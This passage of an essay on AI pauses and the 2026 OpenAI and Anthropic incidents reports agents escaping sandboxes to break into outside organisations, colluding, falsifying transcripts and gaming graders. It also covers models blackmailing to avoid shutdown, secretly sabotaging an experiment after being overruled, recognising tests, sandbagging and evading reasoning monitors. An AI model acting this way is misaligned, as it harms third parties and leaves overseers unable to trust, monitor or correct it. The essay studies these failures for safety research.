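Bostrom's paper supports something similar, although he thinks most long delays are a mistake. He expects a "safety windfall" when the first system capable of becoming superintelligent exists but its developers haven't fully deployed it, because researchers can then study the system directly, and even have it help them, instead of guessing what it will be like. He imagines very fast safety progress for a few weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that.

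In this model, the best pause at that stage often lasts between a few months and a few years. In some versions, it is worth speeding up beforehand to reach the windfall sooner. Bostrom also considers repeated safety tests. The best policy is then to launch early if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fixing a date in advance.

His model has only one launch, but the reasoning could apply to each new generation of AI. If researchers learn most about a system in its first few months, the next launch should come after those months. They would learn much less from waiting another five years. Gaps of a few months would also create little overhang, particularly if a limit on training kept each step small.

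But, as with if-then pauses, this works only if the system is safe to have in a laboratory at all. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström rejects the paper much more strongly, calling it an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Yet even Bostrom, who is willing to accept a large risk of extinction for longer lives, thinks people should usually pause before the most dangerous step.

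Others doubt that people would use the time well. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* argues that developers now have to satisfy roughly the market, whereas during a pause a committee would judge their work. The author thinks this would be worse, partly because a pause probably wouldn't last and would give people destructive incentives. This objection seems stronger against a long pause than a short one, during which customers would keep using existing models and complaining about them. Market feedback is also unreliable for some faults, since customers quickly notice a chatbot's arithmetic errors but may like its flattery.

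The case for gaps therefore depends on what people do during them. Six months could be very valuable if outside investigators use the time to examine a failed model and publish what they find, but may achieve nothing if the company spends it preparing a larger model in secret.

### Stopping at roughly human level

Some people would let development continue until AI reaches about human level, then stop it there. According to *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026), they think AI won't be catastrophically dangerous until after that point, and they expect human-level AI to help with safety research. Under this plan, every model up to human level is a partial try, and development stops just before the critical one. The plan therefore needs both the one-try premise and some transfer of lessons from the partial tries to the critical one. If people could recover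 from anything a stronger AI did, there would be no particular reason to stop at human level.

The first difficulty is getting global agreement. Dickens, who wants to pause as soon as possible, thinks an early pause would be hard to arrange and a pause once AI reaches human level would be even harder. AI that could do most people's jobs would be extremely valuable, and a government that suspected its rivals of continuing might see stopping as a military risk. A leading company could stop alone, but only for as long as its lead lasted. In Alexander's example, if the West were two years ahead of China, it could pause for slightly less than two years. Bostrom thinks the real lead is a few months at most.

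If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, Bostrom thinks both countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres were idle. They would need the inspectors and rules ready in advance, since they would have little time to negotiate once AI was near the limit. Clearer evidence of danger could make agreement easier, but so much money and power would be at stake that nobody should count on it.

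An early pause might provide some practice at pausing. A reader of Katja Grace's *AI pause: the case for ASAP* doubted this. The reader's impression was that more people came to see the Covid restrictions as a mistake afterwards, so having imposed them once wouldn't necessarily make it easier to impose them again. Bostrom similarly warns that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse a later one that matters.

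The second difficulty is knowing where to stop. A model can be much better than people at programming and much worse at running a shop, so there may be no single moment when it reaches human level. A human-level system could also be dangerous, because a company can run many copies of it. If a company ran 100,000 copies of a model only as good as an ordinary engineer around the clock, they would do as much work in a week as 420,000 engineers working 40 hours each. A group like that might be able to take over even if no single copy could, so running it might already be the critical try.

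It might also improve AI so quickly that AI systems pass human level before anyone has agreed to stop there. The plan therefore needs a safety margin, as an if-then pause does. But a larger margin means the AI can help less with safety research, and a large enough margin would require stopping now, as Dickens wants.

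## Pauses that followed real failures in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.) Both companies paused part of their work, made repairs and started again, and OpenAI had to pause a second time in September. People had mostly argued about pauses after partial tries in theory, but now they had several real ones to study.

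### Break-ins during tests

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, and it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents bypassed both restrictions, shared what they found and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

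OpenAI let two people from METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were in contact with each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had unknowingly given many of them impossible tasks, so they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored the test. Most had already got the right answers by cheating, but expected the program to check how they got them. The program didn't check, so the attack didn't improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others from copying private data.

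According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the test machines connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions said they weren't. In three tests, Claude looked for a made-up target and broke into real organisations instead. In one case, it reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

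The three tests involved three different models, which behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. The oldest continued its attack. Another noticed the signs but concluded again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging but warns against concluding much from three incidents.

The failure on 20 September was smaller. A research model that OpenAI was training got stuck on a search task. It was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to a chatbot outside the company. The first answer was that the capital of France is Paris. This probably harmed nobody. But OpenAI admitted that its argument for the safety of the training had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, according to a company report quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training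 of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

### How long it took to notice

An OpenAI agent left its first message for other agents on 12 May, during training. Later that month, a team at OpenAI saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a system failure in early July didn't know how significant this was. They rebuilt the affected system by 8 July and restarted the tests. The agents were in contact with each other and online again the same day.

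OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. That day, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

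The investigators also found that agents had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The changes were all small in scale, but agents had researched ways to edit or delete more. An AI system that can alter its own records threatens recovery, as Viking 1's faulty update did. Enough of the record survived in this case, but it was so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

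Anthropic took even longer. Its earliest break-ins happened in April, and it found them on 24 July, only because OpenAI's disclosure three days earlier had prompted it to look. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs in full would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

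On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed more cases, in which its agents had done unexpected things while searching US government websites over the summer. In one case, they went beyond their instructions by taking freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posting it elsewhere online. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

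OpenAI responded much faster to the incident of 20 September than it had in July, when it was days late. The run should have stopped automatically, but staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged a monitor's alert. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, said that staff who receive an alert of the highest priority should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If this alert was in that class, the response was two hours late.

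OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring with that attack in mind, so the attack is an easy test.

### What stopped and what restarted it

Much of the stopped work was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. The table draws on the companies' own accounts, including Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The end date of the September pause comes from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

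| Failure | What the company stopped | For how long | What had to happen before it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Research work in which frontier models could run code or use the internet | It varied; some work was still on hold in late August | Each kind of work had to meet new security rules |
| The same | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger test environments and wider monitoring |
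| The same | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements, and smaller runs to check how models behaved |
| Claude breaks into three organisations | Outside tests of unreleased models' hacking ability and, briefly, Anthropic's own | Both had resumed by 31 August | Monitors that can block an action, better isolation, and rules for outside testers |
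| The same | Higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning | Several weeks; some were still on hold on 31 August | A similar monitor, and a manual review of the riskiest environments |
| OpenAI's research model gets online | All training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days, by OpenAI's count | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attempts to break out |

The 11 days are counted from the incident to 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to halt development to 25 September, so the wider pause may have lasted only about six days. OpenAI's summer pause was also a response to GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, so the attack on Hugging Face alone might not have led to it.

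These pauses were short because most of the conditions for ending them were engineering tasks. The companies set the conditions themselves and decided when they had met them. Part of the expense is permanent. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A rival that skips the monitoring saves that money, so the pressure to skimp on safety continues after the pause ends.

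Competition may also have affected what the companies said in public. In mid-August, Anthropic insisted that it didn't need to slow down because its safety measures were good enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic revealed that it had held back some of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

In April, before it knew about any of the break-ins, Anthropic had also tried something like a pause. It froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of them, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating and tasks that were broken. Some faulty environments still got through, in some cases because a human reviewer dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm.

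To find out how much this mattered, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations partly based on the summer's incidents, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly. The experiment is decent evidence that cheating in training is one cause of such behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't think it is the only one. Supporters of a pause hope people will use the time for research like this.

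### Failures after the repairs

OpenAI also built a test from its failure, using the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and giving models an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. With the usual safeguards switched off, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them 56% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That suggests OpenAI had learned something about this kind of failure.

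The next failure came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run and involved a different weakness. The model responsible failed even though its training had already "correctly penalised this behaviour", and OpenAI decided not to resume training it.

During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says that none of these routes was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. Even so, the August repairs had left serious flaws, which is a good argument for the September pause and a reason to think the summer one ended too soon.

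One of the flaws was in Brotli, a tool that many websites use to compress data. Its maintainers had fixed the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them about it. People therefore kept using the faulty version for months after the fix.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported more weaknesses from a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its product safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, they had not verified this.

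Nobody can be sure that a search for flaws has found them all, but a second team's search can help estimate how many are left. Suppose one team finds 10 flaws, another finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws, so it probably finds about 40% of all flaws, which puts the total at 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20. Together the teams found 14 different flaws, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. A company could require a low estimate before release, with outsiders as the second team.

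Sometimes a company catches a failure before it does any harm outside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for very long tasks that, when staff tried it out, failed in new ways that the usual tests had missed. OpenAI therefore paused access and used the failures to write new tests. It published this account on 20 July, the day it discovered that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face.

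At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits. Shelving a release protects customers, but it would not have prevented the failures of July and 20 September, which both happened while OpenAI was testing or training models.

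### Survival without a critical try

Nobody has suggested that the agents could have disempowered humanity, and they seem to have been trying to get a better score on a test. So none of these failures was a critical try, and they are not evidence for or against the one-try premise.

These cases give little support to the strong many-tries view, because people did not end the attack by noticing it and stepping in. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and OpenAI learned of its own part in it eight days later. After OpenAI restarted its tests on 8 July, the agents took three days to get into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took eight more to notice anything. Operators that much slower than the system they are supposed to correct can recover only if the system isn't trying to do lasting damage.

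An optimist can reply that OpenAI had left out several ordinary precautions. The agents in the July tests ran without the instructions and controls that OpenAI uses in its products, and when the company added some of these in a later experiment, their tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also wasn't using its best monitors on these tests. On this account, the attack was an accident that the company could have avoided with precautions it already had. But the same is true of many industrial accidents, and a company that leaves out its precautions once may do so again.

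The weak many-tries view fits these events better. Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had stopped its own tests and begun reviewing them. Both companies found probable causes, changed how they trained and monitored their models, and published much of what they had learned for others to use. But they learned these lessons late, and their first fixes were incomplete. In terms of the earlier calculation, each failure reduced the remaining risk by an unknown amount.

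### Calls to pace the frontier

Anthropic distinguishes between two kinds of pacing. One company can put safety before speed whenever they conflict, as both companies did to some extent in 2026. The industry can also slow down together, which requires governments and a way to check that everyone complies. The July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signers include some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees, called for more coordination of this kind. Anthropic says it wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for such coordination as soon as possible.

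In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match it.

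Neither the letter nor the essay depends on the one-try premise. If every AI failure were recoverable, people would still want to prevent another attack on a company like Hugging Face, and developers in a race would still be tempted to skip the monitoring that might prevent it. Their case is stronger on the weak view, because coordination could give everyone time to learn from one failure before the next model arrives. Amodei writes that AI has begun to help improve itself across the industry. If he is right, the time between models will shrink unless someone deliberately keeps it from shrinking.

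Evaluators inside the companies are useful on any of these views. METR's investigators reached OpenAI more than two weeks after the attack began. OpenAI decided which dates and questions they could examine, and did not include its repairs. An evaluator already working there in May might have recognised the early signs, or at least asked why nobody had acted on them.

These proposals don't settle how much to slow down, for how long, or what would end the slowdown. They would create the means to pause, which people who disagree about the premise can support together. Those people would probably disagree again once somebody had to decide how fast to go. Someone who expects only recoverable failures might be satisfied with a few weeks of repairs after each incident. OpenAI seems to have something like this in mind, since it told Condon's news agency that it expects to have to "hit pause" again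 as new problems emerge. Someone who thinks the next model might be the critical try would need a pause that begins before any incident.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied in September that the industry doesn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. His example shows that a company can stop by itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic had also been responsible for their own safety, and some of their failures went unnoticed for months. Leaving the decision to each company is reasonable if companies can find their failures in time and repair them afterwards.

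President Trump thinks that fears about AI are overblown. He told reporters in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that people wanted to stop its progress "because we're leading China by a lot". This is an odd reason to refuse a short pause, because a country with a large lead can pause briefly and still be ahead. The objection would be stronger if the lead were only a few months, as Bostrom believes it is. That same week, Trump had agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI's dangers and coordinate efforts to keep it safe.

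Trump and Zuckerberg are both relying on later failures being about as repairable as those of 2026. If later failures are harder to repair, a country with no way to slow or stop AI development will be in the worst position to respond.

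## How far lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones

OpenAI and Anthropic made fixes after their models misbehaved in the summer of 2026, but both companies will soon replace those models with stronger ones. If the fixes keep working on each new model, people can hope to reach the critical try well prepared, as the weak many-tries view expects. If the fixes stop working on one of them, the case for halting before the critical try is much stronger.

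The most direct way to tell whether lessons carry over is to check whether a fix found on one generation of models still works on the next or becomes less effective as models grow more capable. People also need tests that still detect the fault in a stronger model, because if the fix and the test both fail, the stronger model will look as safe as the old one. And they need to learn enough from the weaker model to predict new faults.

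### A cure for blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test. This looks like a fix that has lasted several generations.

The fault arose because Anthropic had trained Claude 4 to behave well almost entirely on ordinary chats without tools. This had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but that lesson didn't carry over to agents that could act by themselves.

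*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of resisting temptations very like those in the test reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as the largest set of examples that closely resembled the test, even though the conversations were much less like the test and contained about a twenty-eighth as much text. They also improved the model's behaviour more in a broader audit.

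The first perfect score in the series means very little, partly because of the near-copies. Anthropic used them to train only two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 also remarked in many runs that they were being tested. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic's report on Haiku 4.5 gives this as a reason not to trust the results.

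The scores of Opus 4.5 and later models are better evidence, because Anthropic didn't train them on near-copies of the test scenario, though they may still recognise it because it is so well known. Kutasov and colleagues also found that, in a small model, the improvement survived further training. But that training was also meant to make the model harmless, so the result doesn't show that the improvement would survive months of training for capability. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale.

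Models can still misbehave in new situations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put 12 models from six companies into a fictional AI laboratory, 20 times each. The model's colleagues planned an experiment that it had reason to object to, and they had overruled earlier objections. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never hid any.

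But many of those ten interfered openly. Opus 4.5 did so in 8 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. Whatever stopped the blackmail may have helped keep these models honest, but it didn't reliably make them accept decisions they opposed. The figures are rough, since even a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could have a true rate of up to about 14%. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would cause misbehavior and developed this one mainly with Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn against using it to rank models.

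### From small models to larger ones

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested transfer across model sizes more systematically in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten common faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with harmful requests). For each fault, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The agents had up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt, and were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

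The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. Anthropic reports that the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Methods tuned to a single benchmark didn't generalise, which fits what Kutasov and colleagues found about training on near-copies of a test.

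This is good evidence that a method can carry over to larger models, because the researchers applied it from scratch to each one. It's less clear how much this shows about more capable models. A model 4.7 times as large isn't 4.7 times as capable, and even the larger models were far weaker than the frontier models of 2026.

Chen and colleagues also asked a Claude model to align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The trained model scored 65% in an audit covering the ten faults, while the released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 scored 156 and 158 on a general index of capability, so the gap between them was tiny. The researchers also did not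 test whether the improvement would survive extensive training on other tasks.

The idea of using a weaker model to train a stronger one comes from a 2023 experiment on "weak-to-strong generalisation". A weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a strong model learns from the labels. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise an AI smarter than themselves, and the experiment tests how much of its ability the strong model still shows after learning from flawed labels.

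Wen, Qiu and colleagues returned to the problem of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, this time with a team of nine AI agents. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion.

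One of the agents' leading methods scored 0.78 on the small models. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, it improved results by half a point, too small a gain to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge and that a better set-up might work. One attempt doesn't settle whether such methods carry over, but it shows that a method that nearly solves the problem on small models can achieve almost nothing on a commercial one.

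People might avoid such jumps by moving in small steps, with each model helping to supervise a slightly stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) used the results of four games between weaker and stronger models to estimate how well such a chain would work. The overall gap was 400 points on the Elo scale, at which the stronger player in chess scores about ten points out of eleven. Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debating game, but only 13.5% in a game about finding hidden traitors, 10.0% when the overseer had to find a flaw planted in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fell further with stronger systems. Games are a rough stand-in for real supervision, but these results suggest that moving in small steps doesn't guarantee safety.

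A chain of this kind can also fail without anyone noticing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how AI agents that honestly try to align their successor could produce research that looks convincing but contains a systematic error. If people and agents both miss the error, they will be confident about the next model without good reason. This is most likely where success is hard to measure. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that existing benchmarks can measure, so their success is weak evidence about the harder cases.

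### Models that recognise tests

All these results rely on tests, which are useful only if a model behaves roughly the same way outside them. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If this awareness grows with capability, tests will become less reliable as models become more dangerous.

One way to look for evaluation awareness is with a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts from a model's internal numbers whether a prompt belongs to a test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports results from probes of 15 models, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The probes worked better on larger models, and the improvement followed a smooth curve. But the researchers left the Qwen family out of the main analysis because its results were odd, and it didn't fit the curve.

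*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) revisits whether evaluation awareness rises with model size. It covers 11 models, six of them from Qwen, and finds that awareness does not simply rise with size within every family. There is less doubt that the ability exists. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the best probe for each of six open models correctly distinguished a test prompt from an ordinary one more than 70% of the time when given one of each, compared with 50% for guessing.

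A probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model acts on it. In the laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspecting a test didn't ensure good behaviour.

A smooth rise in evaluation awareness would be partly good news, because people could use the trend to predict how well the next model would recognise tests. At least that lesson from weaker systems would carry over to stronger ones. An irregular pattern is harder to plan for, even if the average level is lower.

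### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

If people can't trust how a model behaves in tests, they can try reading its reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can search this text for signs of misconduct. Chen and colleagues used such a monitor to check the AI systems they used as researchers and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not reveal them.

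Monitoring a model's reasoning has already become less reliable at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to contain anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without detection, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage. According to Forkast, a news site, a measure of the model's control over its own written reasoning rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. OpenAI's full report on the model calls the decline in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

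OpenAI also says Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's (invented figures), the flags would halve even if the two models behaved equally badly. The improvement is probably at least partly real, since Astra also did better in OpenAI's other alignment tests and the evasion appeared mainly when testers asked for it. Still, it's hard to compare two models when the monitor works less well on one of them.

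Astra's design may be part of the cause, because some of its computation runs in internal loops that don't appear as words. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Much of what people had learned about monitoring would then be useless on the newer models. That failure to carry over would result from a design choice that companies could still make differently. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

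Researchers may also be able to reverse some of the damage when a model's written reasoning becomes a poor guide to what the model will do. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presents a training method that makes the reasoning a better guide. It worked on models that researchers had deliberately given this problem, but nobody has yet shown that it works on stronger agents that developed the problem without anyone intending it.

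### Two readings of the same results

None of the models in these experiments could have disempowered humanity, so all the evidence comes from partial tries. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that models aren't yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to be catastrophic.

Yudkowsky thinks the change at the critical try will be larger than any that people have tested, so even a fix that has worked for ten generations of AI systems has not been tested in the situation that matters. His critics expect that change to be another small step, so they count a long record of success as evidence that the fix will work again. They could fairly complain that a theory is very hard to refute if it predicts that everything will go well until the disaster.

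A calculation with invented odds shows how much evidence such a record provides. It starts with equal confidence in three theories about a fix: that it is equally reliable at every step, that it is weak at every step, or that it works well until the critical try, when its reliability drops sharply. It then assumes that the fix survives ten ordinary steps in a row.

| Theory | Chance of surviving each ordinary step | Chance of surviving the critical step | Confidence in the theory beforehand | Confidence after ten successes |
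|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 95% | 95% | 33% | 50% |
| Weak | 50% | 50% | 33% | Under 0.1% |
| Cliff | 95% | 20% | 33% | 50% |

The ten successes nearly rule out the weak theory. But they were equally likely under the steady and cliff theories, so they don't favor either one. The overall chance that the fix survives the critical step rises only from 55% to 57.5%. The critics' evidence is therefore strong against the claim that lessons hardly ever transfer, but very weak against Yudkowsky's more specific claim.

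Testing that claim before the critical try requires a case where the two remaining theories disagree. Suppose believers in the cliff also gave fixes only a 20% chance of surviving some earlier change, such as the arrival of models that reliably recognise tests. If a fix survived that change, confidence in the steady theory would rise from 50% to about 83%. If it failed, confidence would fall to about 6%. Both sides would have to agree on the prediction in advance, and on a check that a model couldn't fool by behaving well.

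Several other results should make someone who expects a cliff less sure of it. One would be a fix that was developed on small models and worked without changes on a much stronger one, which the method tried on Sonnet 4 did not do. Another would be accurate predictions of new faults. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster on past models to predict one generation's failures from what was known about the previous generation. If forecasts published before each release included most of the serious faults that later appeared, it would be much harder to argue that stronger models fail in ways nobody can foresee.

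Someone who expects lessons from weaker systems to keep carrying over to stronger ones should become more worried if a fix that had worked for several generations suddenly failed, especially if the usual tests gave no warning. A perfect score that depended on recognising the test should worry them too. Researchers can already check for this dependence by adjusting a model's internal numbers to strengthen or weaken its awareness that it is being tested. They could weaken that awareness in the Claude models that have perfect scores and run the blackmail test again. If the blackmail returned, the apparent fix would have depended partly on the models recognising the test. If the models still behaved well, that would be stronger evidence for transfer than another perfect score.
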